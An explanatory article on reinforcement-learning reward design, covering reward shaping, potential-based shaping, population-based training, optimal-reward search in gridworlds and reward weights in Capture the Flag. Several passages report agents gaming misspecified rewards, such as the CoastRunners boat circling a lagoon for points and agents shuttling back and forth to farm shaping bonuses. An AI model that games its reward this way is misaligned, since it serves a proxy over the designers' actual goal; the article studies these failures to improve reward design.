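# Population-based training and misleading dense rewards: selecting inner rewards by wins and losses

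## Dense rewards, sparse outcomes and the two-tier training loop

Population-based training (PBT) trains many neural networks side by side. Weak networks periodically copy strong ones and continue with slightly altered settings. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard et al., 2017), from DeepMind, introduced the method, mainly to tune technical settings such as the learning rate. Researchers in reinforcement learning have since used it to tune the reward as well. Each agent learns from a dense reward, which arrives often but only approximates what the designers want. A slower process then uses a sparse outcome, such as who won the match, to decide which agents and rewards stay in the population. Researchers use both signals because an exact statement of the task, such as "win", usually makes a poor training signal, and the signals that train well describe the task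 only roughly.

### Policies and returns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, nowadays usually a neural network. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

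```
return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …
```

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 324 steps away counts for about 4% as much as an immediate one, so γ largely determines how far ahead the agent can usefully plan. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

Many agents of this kind learn by policy gradients. The agent plays some episodes, and the algorithm compares the return after each action with the expected return. It then adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to higher-than-expected returns more likely.

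### Why a win or a loss is hard to learn from

A reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the match, describes the task exactly but gives the algorithm very little information to learn from. An agent that starts with random actions may rarely win because of anything it did. When it does win, the reward doesn't show which of its actions helped. After a loss, training makes the good moves less likely along with the bad ones, and only averaging over a great many matches separates them. This is called the credit assignment problem, and it can prevent learning altogether. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) reports that agents trained only on the match result learned nothing in a team game where each player takes 4,500 actions a match.

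In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of twelve families of methods, Bahrpeyma (2026) still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which designers add rewards along the way, such as for passing a checkpoint or getting nearer to a goal. The agent then learns something from almost every stretch of play. But it now maximises the sum of all its rewards, and the behaviour that earns the most reward may not be the behaviour that best achieves the task.

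### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a much-cited case of an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The researchers trained the agent on the score because they assumed it would reflect the aim well enough.

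The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. The inner reward is whatever the agent's learning algorithm maximises, here the points. The outer objective is the measure by which the designers judge the result, here a finished race. An inner reward is misleading when maximising it lowers the outer objective or fails to raise it.

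In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) classify the boat as a case of poorly designed reward shaping, since the reward for hitting targets changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. They add that such mistakes matter more as algorithms improve, because a strong learner may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss. The classification is debatable, because on OpenAI's account the points were used in place of a reward for racing, not added to one. An older example shows more clearly how a bonus can affect a task that already has a correct reward.

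In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) show the same mistake in a small example. The bicycle moves along a short chain of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so each round trip gains 1. Without discounting, an agent that shuttles back and forth forever collects unlimited reward, whereas one that goes straight to the goal collects little more than 100 before the episode ends.

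Most of the harm from misleading dense rewards comes from repetition. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that bonuses which recur at every step can favour long episodes or a delayed finish. A bonus that the agent can collect only once doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which course of action earns the most total reward.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

One kind of bonus is free of this fault. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that gives each state a number, typically a rough score of how promising the state is. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add the term

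```
F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

to the reward for every move from a state s to a next state s′ without changing which policies are optimal. The reason becomes visible when one writes out the discounted sum of these terms over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, … s_T:

```
[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …
    = γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)
```

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. If the designer sets the potential of terminal states to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on the starting state, so the agent's actions can't change it. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. Setting the potential to zero at terminal states is the only condition on Φ in tasks with finite episodes, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward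 Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), and the ranking is preserved even if the potential changes during training.

On Klassen's chain, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the successive positions work. A move forward still earns the extra 3, but a move back now loses 3, so a round trip has a net reward of −2, the same as without shaping.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any bonus that is not a difference of potentials may make some inferior policy optimal (multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is also harmless, but it adds no guidance). A bonus of another form may still work well on a particular task, but nobody can know this from its form alone.

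The theorem is about which policy is best, and an agent in training is far from that policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the effect on learning in small grid mazes where the agent sees only the few squares in front of it. They first tried a bonus of the faulty kind, which rewards every step closer to the goal but doesn't penalize steps away. They calculated that an agent moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares collects a discounted total of about 2.0, while the task's own reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. The agent did not learn the task in any of the 20 runs with this bonus.

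With the correct formula, the results depended on the potential. In a maze with a strip of deadly lava, a potential that measured the shortest walkable path to the goal sped up learning. One that measured the straight-line distance did no better than no shaping and more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. The extra deaths happen because the potential is zero at terminal states, and lava ends the episode. Halfway along the route, the straight-line potential is about −0.5, so stepping into lava immediately earns about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. The shaping rewards add up to the same total over a whole episode either way, so avoiding lava remains optimal, but an agent still close to random play responds first to the immediate difference.

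The best potential would be the true value of each state, which is the return an optimal policy would collect from there, but knowing those values would make training unnecessary.

Games usually give points for events, and these points are not differences of potentials. If an agent gets a point for each opponent it tags and keeps those points to the end of the match, its total depends on how it played. A designer could turn the tag reward into a difference of potentials by letting Φ be the number of tags so far. Then, with no discounting, the agent earns 1 for each tag and loses all of these points at the final step of the match, so tags can no longer distort the ranking of policies. A designer who keeps the plain bonus has to find the right size for it. The theorem doesn't help with that, so the designer has to try several sizes and see which produce agents that win.

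### Two objectives

The search for such sizes has two levels, and Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues wrote them down as a pair of optimisation problems. Slightly simplified, with π for the policy, they read:

```
J_inner(π | w)  =  E[ Σ γ^t · w(ρ_t) ]

J_outer(w, φ)   =  P( the team of π_wφ wins )

π_wφ            =  the policy that training on J_inner produces, given w and φ
```

Here ρ_t is the game event at time t, such as a tag or a goal, and w is a table of weights that turns each event into a reward. The letter φ covers the other settings of the learning process, such as the learning rate. E is an average over matches, and P is a probability. The top line is ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds the policy that collects the most discounted inner reward under fixed weights. The middle line is a search for the weights and settings whose resulting policy wins most often. The discounted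 rewards affect the probability of winning only through the policy they produce, so a reward that doesn't resemble winning is acceptable on the outer level if agents trained on it win. That probability also depends on whom the agent plays with and against, which matters a good deal when all of these players are learning too.

Wins and losses can work as a signal on the outer level even where they fail on the inner one. The learning algorithm must divide credit among thousands of actions within a match, while the outer process only has to count how often each agent wins. The outer process also has far fewer numbers to set, because it adjusts a short table of reward weights and a few settings rather than all the connections in a network. However, every trial of a new w requires a stretch of training, because a reward's effect shows only after an agent has learned from it.

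*Combining Evolution and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Policy Search* (Sigaud, 2022) gives another reason to combine learning with selection, which applies even when the inner reward is sound. A policy gradient is estimated from a limited sample and can be badly wrong, yet the algorithm applies it without checking whether the policy improved. Selection adds that check by evaluating whole policies and discarding the poor ones. Some methods instead optimize the outer objective with a meta-gradient, which they compute by differentiating that objective through the learning step. PBT doesn't need this derivative because it compares agents and copies the better ones.

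### Population-based training, step by step

The general form of PBT, from Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, keeps a population of models, each with its own network weights θ and settings h. When the settings include reward weights, the loop runs as follows.

1. Train. Each agent takes ordinary learning steps on its own inner reward, with its own settings.
2. Evaluate. Each agent receives a score on the outer objective. In the 2017 experiments with reinforcement learning this was its average over the last 10 episodes.
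3. Copy. Once an agent has trained for long enough since its last change (between 1 and 10 million steps in those experiments), the program compares it with the rest. Under one rule, truncation selection, an agent in the bottom 20% takes over the network weights and settings of a random agent from the top 20%. Under another, each agent faces one randomly drawn rival and copies it if a statistical test finds the rival's score to be reliably higher.
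4. Mutate. An agent that has just copied another changes the copied settings, typically by multiplying each of them at random by 1.2 or 0.8. Sometimes it draws a fresh value from the original range instead.
5. Continue. Training resumes from the copied network under the mutated settings.

At the end, the designers keep the agent with the highest score. Each agent checks the shared record of scores on its own schedule, so the population has no generations or central clock. The procedure therefore takes about as long as one ordinary training run, given enough machines to train the population in parallel.

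The experiments compared PBT with random search, in which the same number of agents train with randomly drawn settings and never copy each other. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a suite of three-dimensional navigation and memory tasks, PBT with 40 agents raised the final score from 93% to 106% of human performance. The score rose from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, but only from 36% to 39% on six StarCraft II mini-games. Populations of 10 or fewer gave erratic results, while 20 to 40 agents were enough for consistent gains. The paper describes the method as greedy because it favours whatever scores best now, and a small population can get stuck.

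These results are weaker evidence about misleading rewards than they may look. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the score that governed the copying was the same episodic reward that the tasks set the agents to maximise, so the inner and outer objectives differed little. The translation experiment in the same paper comes closer to separating them. The networks trained by gradient descent, while the copying was based on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality that training can seldom optimise directly. BLEU on the test set rose from 22.30 for a heavily tuned baseline to 22.65. The paper's only requirement for the two measures is that "they ought to be correlated", and a misleading reward is one for which that correlation fails in some situations.

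A toy problem in the paper shows how selection can make up for a defective training signal. The true objective is 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), which is highest when both parameters are zero, but the learners can follow only a substitute, 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²). Two workers start at θ = (0.9, 0.9). One has h = (1, 0) and reduces only θ₀, while the other has h = (0, 1) and reduces only θ₁. On their own, both stall at a true score of about 0.4. When the weaker worker copies the better one's solution every four steps and slightly perturbs its direction, the pair reaches the optimum. Copying accounts for most of the improvement, and the perturbation adds a little. The defect is mild, however, because each substitute ignores one parameter but following it never lowers the true score. The boat in the lagoon, by contrast, had to give up the race to raise its points.

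### The policy travels with its reward

When an agent copies another, it takes both the trained network and the settings. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues tested on DeepMind Lab how much each contributes. Copying only the networks helped somewhat, but copying both worked best. They also trained agents from the start with the settings PBT had reached by the end, and these agents did worse than those trained with the full method. A good part of the benefit therefore came from changing the settings during training.

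PBT selects an agent's network and reward as a pair, so the agent's win rate reflects everything its network has learned, under all the rewards that it and its predecessors ever had. A strong network can keep winning long after a mutation has spoiled its reward, and other agents may copy the spoiled reward in the meantime. A good new reward can also go to a network that is already losing. The final reward weights are therefore those that worked for a particular line of policies at particular stages, and they are not guaranteed to train a new agent well.

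### A worked example: tags and captures

An invented game makes the mechanism concrete. Two teams try to capture each other's flags, and players can also tag opponents, which puts them out of play for a moment. Suppose that an agent can learn one of two styles. Tagging play yields 10 tags and 0.5 captures a game on average and wins 30% of games. Capturing play yields 2 tags and 2 captures and wins 70%. A tag is worth 1 in the inner reward and a capture is worth c. Leaving discounting aside, the inner returns are:

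```
tagging play:    10 + 0.5c
capturing play:   2 + 2c
```

Capturing play earns more when 2 + 2c > 10 + 0.5c, that is, when 1.5c > 8, or c > 5.33. Below that value the inner reward is misleading, and the better the learning algorithm works, the more surely it produces an agent that loses 70% of its games. (Only the ratio of the two weights matters. Doubling both would leave the preferred style unchanged.)

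Let the population start at c = 4 and let mutation multiply c by 1.2 or 0.8. Two increases in a row take it past the threshold:

| Capture weight c | Return, tagging play | Return, capturing play | Style with the higher return | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 12.00 | 10.00 | tagging | 30% |
| 4.80 | 12.40 | 11.60 | tagging | 30% |
| 5.76 | 12.88 | 13.52 | capturing | 70% |

The step from 4 to 4.8 covers more than half of the ratio between 4 and the threshold, but it has no effect on the number of wins. An agent at 4.8 plays exactly like an agent at 4, or one that mutated down to 3.2, so other agents copy it only by luck. Selection on outcomes therefore doesn't favour the first increase, and the population has to drift to the threshold. If increases and decreases are equally likely, a given line of descent has a one in four chance of getting the two increases it needs in its first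 two mutations. A line that first falls to 3.2 needs three increases in a row from there, which bring it to 5.53.

The middle row also shows why copying must be based on wins. An agent with c = 4.8 gets an inner return of 12.40, compared with 12.00 at c = 4, only because each capture counts for more. If agents copied whoever had the highest inner return, the capture weight would keep rising whether or not play improved, and a weight on something useless in another game would rise just as easily.

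An agent that mutates to 5.76, past the threshold, still has to learn capturing play, because it has inherited a network that plays for tags. Its incentive to do so is small, since 13.52 exceeds 12.88 by only about 5%. If it is compared with another agent before it learns the new style, it still wins 30% of its games and may be overwritten by an agent with c = 4. This is why PBT has a waiting period after each change. Once the agent wins 70% of its games, the others copy both its network and its reward weights, so they don't have to rediscover capturing play.

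The example has only two styles, which makes it starker than most real games. Where intermediate styles exist, a somewhat higher c may produce somewhat more capturing and a few more wins, so selection can raise c gradually. The size of the mutations also matters. When training image generators, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues multiplied settings by 2.0 or 0.5. In the invented game, a single doubling would take c from 4 to 8, where capturing play earns 18 against 14 for the other style, and no line would have to drift there. The same rule could also halve a weight that was already right.

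## Early searches for the reward that serves a learner best

In the game of tags and captures, mutation had to produce, by chance, a capture weight above the threshold. When a task is small enough, a designer can instead try every candidate reward, training a new learner on each and measuring what it achieves. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) did this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, years before PBT existed. They wanted to explain why animals find play and exploration rewarding in themselves, when the benefit to survival or reproduction comes only later. They suggested that evolution selects rewards by what animals do after learning from them.

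### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write the search as a single formula. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

```
r*  =  argmax  E[ F(h) ]      with  M ~ P  and  h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩
       r in R
```

- A is the learner, including its algorithm, its way of representing the world and its settings.
- R is the set of reward functions that the designer is willing to consider.
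- P is a probability distribution over environments, and M is one environment drawn from it.
- h is the history of one life, that is, everything that happens while A learns from the reward r in M.
- F is the fitness function, which gives each history a number.

The optimal reward r* is the member of R with the highest average fitness. The formula has the same two levels as the pair of objectives for winning matches, with fitness in place of the probability of a win. But F is measured over the agent's whole life, including the early part before it has learned much, so a reward that teaches a skill quickly scores higher than one that teaches the same skill slowly.

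R must contain the fitness-based reward, which gives the agent reward exactly when its fitness rises. The optimal reward therefore can't, by definition, do worse than the fitness-based one. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does better.

### The hungry-thirsty gridworld

The best-known of these experiments takes place on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their locations change only between lives. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and ends hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water and ends thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. A thirsty agent can't eat. Fitness rises by one for each step on which the agent is not hungry, and drinking does not itself add to fitness.

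The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the discounted reward that will follow each action in each state. After every step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it just took towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. A life lasts 75,000 steps.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each consisting of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They simulated many lives with each function, under a range of learning and exploration rates, and kept the best average fitness. Every life began with an untrained agent, so, unlike under PBT, fitness depended on the reward and not on an inherited network. The search requires a lot of computation, since even a single life for each function takes 243 million steps in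 total.

| State of the agent | Fitness for the step | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top two rows matter most. Fitness is the same in these two states, but the best reward is 0.04 lower per step when the agent is thirsty. If only eating is rewarded, drinking brings no benefit until the agent has crossed the grid and eaten, and Q-learning has to pass that value back square by square until it reaches the water. With a thirst penalty, drinking raises the reward on the next step. Both hungry states still have negative rewards, so the agent gains nothing by staying at the water and drinking repeatedly.

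All the reward functions that beat the best fitness-based one had a thirst penalty, and fitness peaked sharply when that penalty was 0.04. With some other functions, the agent was free of thirst for far more of its life but ate too rarely. The penalty that helped at 0.04 thus becomes a misleading reward when it is somewhat larger.

Part of the improvement over a plain reward for eating was unrelated to water. A reward of zero for hunger and a positive number for eating did very poorly, while fitness-based rewards that made hunger slightly negative did better. Singh and colleagues attribute this to exploration. The estimates in the table start near zero, so when every hungry step has a negative reward, the actions the agent has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, and it tries the rest. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best in a task of this kind,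 so the gain came entirely from how the agent learned.

Shaping bonuses that don't change the best policy can also speed up learning, but Singh and colleagues (2010) argue that they can't replace this kind of search. They cite Wiewiora's proof that adding such a bonus is equivalent to starting the learner with different estimates, which experience gradually overwrites. In another of their experiments, an agent gets its food from two boxes, and after opening one it has a single step in which to eat before the food escapes. In one version the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so a bonus that wore off during that time would have been little use. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger by only 0.01 while a box was half open and by 0.05 otherwise. An agent with this reward practised opening the boxes while they were empty, and was ready to eat when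 the food came.

### Why a limited learner may need another goal

These learners all fall short of the best possible behaviour, because their lives are short or their algorithms simple. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, turned this observation into a general explanation. Suppose that a designer can build only agents with some limit, for instance on how far ahead they plan. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that in many environments the results will line up as follows, all measured on the designer's true objective:

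```
limited agent,     <    limited agent,      ≤    unlimited agent,
true objective          searched reward          true objective
```

When an agent's limits keep it from working out the best behaviour for the true objective, it often behaves poorly. A different reward can lead the same agent, with the same limits, to behave better. An unlimited agent would find the best behaviour from the true objective alone, so no other reward could improve on it. The advantage of a reward found by search should therefore shrink as the agent's limits loosen, and disappear once they no longer affect what it does.

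They tested this on a 3 by 3 grid whose rows are three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent sees the worm and plans d steps ahead. From some squares it has to look 8 steps ahead to find any reward, so an agent with a smaller d sometimes finds nothing in its plans to choose between and moves at random. The searched rewards had two parts:

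```
R  =  β_E · (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0)  +  β_c · (1 − 1/c)
```

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. With a positive β_c, the agent earns more for actions it hasn't taken recently, which makes it search the grid systematically.

Sorg and colleagues looked for the best pair of weights at every depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the agent doesn't plan and moves at random whatever its reward. At depth 8 and above, the plain reward for worms was as good as any the search found. Between these depths, the best reward found did much better than the plain one, and in some cases it helped as much as two further steps of planning.

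The difference was much larger when the agent could see the worm only from the same square. Singh and colleagues (2010) gave this agent lives of 10,000 steps. When rewarded only for eating, it ate about one worm per life, while an agent that moved at random ate 61. The planner treats its current observation as a full description of the world, so it keeps predicting food where it found food before, and the agent gets stuck. With the best reward the search found, which put most of its weight on the recency term, the agent ate 409 worms. Its model of the world was as wrong as before, but the agent no longer stayed in one place. In longer runs by Sorg and colleagues, it found food at about 65% of the rate of an agent that remembers which corridor ends it has already checked.

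In theory, a reward for fitness alone would be enough if the agent lived long enough in an unchanging environment and its algorithm and representation guaranteed that it would reach the best policy. Singh and colleagues (2010) point out that even then, fitness over the whole life usually depends more on how efficiently the agent learns than on the policy it finally reaches. They quote Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue similarly that a person who understood the world perfectly would leave the most descendants by pursuing only that goal, but that it helps everyone else to value eating and sex for their own sake.

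On this account the best reward depends on the learner's weaknesses, so a good one might carry over to a new environment where the same weakness matters. Sorg and colleagues found some evidence that it does. In one environment the agent couldn't tell apart two squares inside a dark room, and in another a fan blew it back in a way its model couldn't represent. A reward that penalised the agent for entering places where its predictions failed taught it to walk round the obstacle in both. In the dark-room environment it ate 0.0895 worms a step, compared with 0.0138 for an agent rewarded only for eating. The reward weights found for the windy environment did just as well in the dark-room one, at 0.0896. The dark-room weights did slightly worse in the windy environment than the weights found for it, at 0.0782 against 0.0806. But the agent was the same in both environments, so the experiment didn't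 test what happens when the learner changes.

### Evolving the reward

In *Interactions between learning and evolution* (1991), Ackley and Littman used evolution to select neural networks that generated the signal from which each agent learned during its life. Singh and colleagues regard this as close to their own aims, but they note that the evolved signal was a secondary reward. A primary reward, such as the one for eating, is built in, while a secondary reward is an assessment of how promising a situation is. Ackley and Littman's agents inherited this assessment, whereas the agent in the hungry-thirsty experiment has to learn it. Ackley and Littman also had no general definition of the best reward, which the 2009 paper added.

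The original method tries every candidate reward, which soon becomes impossible as the number of values in a reward function grows. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2018) identifies this as the method's weakness. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced the exhaustive search with gradient steps that improve the reward during the agent's life. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming, which keeps a population of small computer programs, lets the better ones survive and randomly alters copies of them. The evolved programs compute a reward from the state of the hungry-thirsty world.

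With hunger and thirst as inputs, evolution found a reward that produced higher fitness than the best of the 3,240 rewards, because it wasn't restricted to a fixed list of values. When Niekum added the agent's coordinates, the search lagged until about the tenth generation, then found a slightly better reward. He also tried adding two or four random numbers as inputs, which slowed the search relatively little. But these were early results on a very small task, and a few irrelevant inputs are an easy test compared with the hundreds of variables in a modern game.

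In the longer study, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) state that searching for a reward should be especially useful when the agent faces a range of environments, the environment changes over time, or the agent's life is short. In his bibliography of genetic programming, W. Langdon notes that the gain looks slight, though statistically significant, in a static environment, and larger when the environment changes or lives are short. This fits the bounded-agent argument, because a learner with little time is further from the best policy. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) evolved rewards by simulating births and deaths, whereas the earlier searches dealt with one agent at a time.

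### Rewards that suit only one learner

The formula for the optimal reward fixes the learner A, so the result is optimal for that learner but may not be optimal for any other. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of the 24 experienced practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. A designer who adjusts a reward until one algorithm does well may end up with a reward that works only with that algorithm. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it beats some alternative under the designer's algorithm and settings but loses to the same alternative on average over a wider range of algorithms and settings.

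They used the hungry-thirsty gridworld again, now with episodes of 200 steps. Each of the four reward values was 0, ±0.05, ±0.1, ±0.5 or ±1. They dropped functions that plainly favour staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each function for 2,000 episodes and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents were not hungry. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. They also compared Q-learning with PPO, A2C and DDQN, three common algorithms for training neural networks. Those take much longer to run, so this comparison covered only 107 functions, all written by people in a study described below.

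They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when the two are unrelated.

| Learners compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
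| Q-learning, learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| DDQN with each of the others; A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A reward's rank under one learner is thus a very poor guide to its rank under another. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because ten agents per function is a small sample and chance differences lower a correlation. But Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases many more times, and those reversals were real. One reward function gave −1 in every state except the one where the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, which earned 0.1. Over 1,000 further runs, agents averaged between about 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger at γ = 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8. A likely reason is that an endless run of −1 has a discounted sum of −100 at γ = 0.99 and only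 −5 at γ = 0.8, so estimates that start near zero take far longer to settle at γ = 0.99.

Even the thirst penalty didn't reliably reappear. The best function at γ = 0.99 gave −0.05 for hunger and 0.5 for its absence, whether or not the agent was thirsty. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 functions was the plain fitness measure. This doesn't quite contradict the 2009 result, because the smallest thirst penalty the list of values allows is 0.05 and the earlier peak was narrow. Episodes of 200 steps are also very different from one life of 75,000. Still, the new results suggest that the earlier optimum depended on the learner and its lifespan as well as on the gridworld.

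In the human study, 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain fitness measure, yet 97% of the participants shaped the reward. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether an agent following it ate as much as one following the best policy for fitness. It did for 83% of the participants when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners, so the other 53% had written a reward that didn't describe the task.

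One participant gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for having only one of the two needs, and 1.0 for having neither. On this person's smaller 4 by 4 grid, food and water can be 3 or 9 steps apart. The chance of crossing without getting thirsty is 0.9³, or 73%, over 3 steps and 0.9⁹, or 39%, over 9. At 9 steps, staying at the water and collecting 0.5 a step earns more reward than crossing to the food, much as the boat in the lagoon stayed with its targets. Most participants (83%) had reasoned about which states were better or worse, but only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

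Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfit their rewards. They counted a participant as overfitting if a reward the participant had tried and discarded did clearly better than the submitted one under a standard version of at least one of three algorithms. One person tried a reward with which DDQN later achieved 138,092 steps without hunger, but submitted one with which it achieved 1,031. The test is looser than their own definition of overfitting because it doesn't check that the submitted reward was the better one under the participant's own settings, so some of the 15 may just have chosen badly.

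Many automated methods find a reward first and then hold it fixed while they tune everything else. Booth and colleagues think it may be better to search for the reward and the other settings together, because the ranking of rewards depends so strongly on the learner. Population-based training already does this when it tunes both reward weights and the learning rate.

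## Capture the Flag: reward weights selected by match results

Jaderberg and colleagues searched for the reward and the other settings together in Capture the Flag, the team game in which agents trained only on the match result learned nothing. They trained 30 agents at once in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each agent learned from its own table of rewards, and match results determined which agents, tables and settings the others copied. *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science*, presents a later version of the work.

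### The game

Two teams of two players start from bases far apart on a map, and each base holds a flag. To score a capture, a player touches the opponents' flag, carries it home and touches their own flag, which must be at the base. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their base after a delay. A player who touches a dropped flag returns it to base if it is their own team's, or picks it up if it is the opponents'. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

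Every match used a randomly chosen map, either an indoor maze or hilly outdoor ground, so the agents couldn't rely on memorising one layout. They saw the game in first person, as a human player would, in images of 84 by 84 pixels. Fifteen times a second, each agent chose one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. The agents couldn't communicate outside the game.

Each agent trained for two billion steps, or about 450,000 matches, which is more than four years of uninterrupted play. Since every match used four agents, the population of 30 played roughly 3.4 million matches in total.

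### Thirteen events and their weights

The game registers 13 kinds of event related to the score, and an agent's inner reward had one weight for each. The designers fixed the sign of every weight, and chance and selection determined its size. Quake III Arena awards its own points for some of these events and shows them to human players on the scoreboard. Jaderberg and colleagues used those points as the fixed reward for their comparison agents.

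| Event | Sign of the evolved weight | Quake's points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| The agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| The agent returns its own team's flag | + | 1 |
| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| The agent tags an opponent who doesn't | + | 1 |
| A teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| A teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| A teammate returns the flag | + | 0 |
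| An opponent tags the agent while it has the flag | − | 0 |
| An opponent tags the agent while it doesn't | − | 0 |
| The opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents return their flag | − | 0 |

Quake's points contain no penalties, so they measure how much an agent's team scores but not what the other side does. Suppose an agent and its teammate capture five flags each and lose the match 10 to 12. At 6 points for each of its own captures and 5 for each of its teammate's, the agent earns 55 points, counting only captures and without discounting. If they capture two each and win 4 to 1, it earns 22. The agent therefore earns more for a high-scoring defeat than for a low-scoring victory. If opposing captures carried a penalty and all weights were equal in size, the capture rewards would add up to the team's lead, which is −2 in the first match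 and +3 in the second.

The evolved tables started from a simple formula:

```
initial weight of event i  =  ε · (+1 or −1, as in the table above)

ε drawn at random between 0.1 and 10, on a logarithmic scale
```

On a logarithmic scale, a value between 0.1 and 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 10. The printed formula has a single ε for each agent, so all 13 of an agent's weights would start at the same size, and the agents would differ only in the overall scale of their rewards. If an agent instead drew a new ε for each event, the population began with 30 quite different rewards, in which one event might count for up to a hundred times as much as another. Which of these happened is unclear from the wording, but it affects how much of the final reward came from mutation and how much from a lucky draw at the start.

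### Who plays whom

For each match, the program picked one agent at random and then three others, with a preference for agents of similar skill. The preference follows a bell curve:

```
preference for a candidate  ∝  exp( −(P − 0.5)² / (2σ²) ),    σ = 1/6
```

P is the estimated probability that the first agent beats the candidate. A candidate that the first agent would beat 70% of the time is about half as likely to be picked as an evenly matched one, and a candidate it would beat 90% of the time is about one-eighteenth as likely. The program then randomly assigned the four agents to the two teams.

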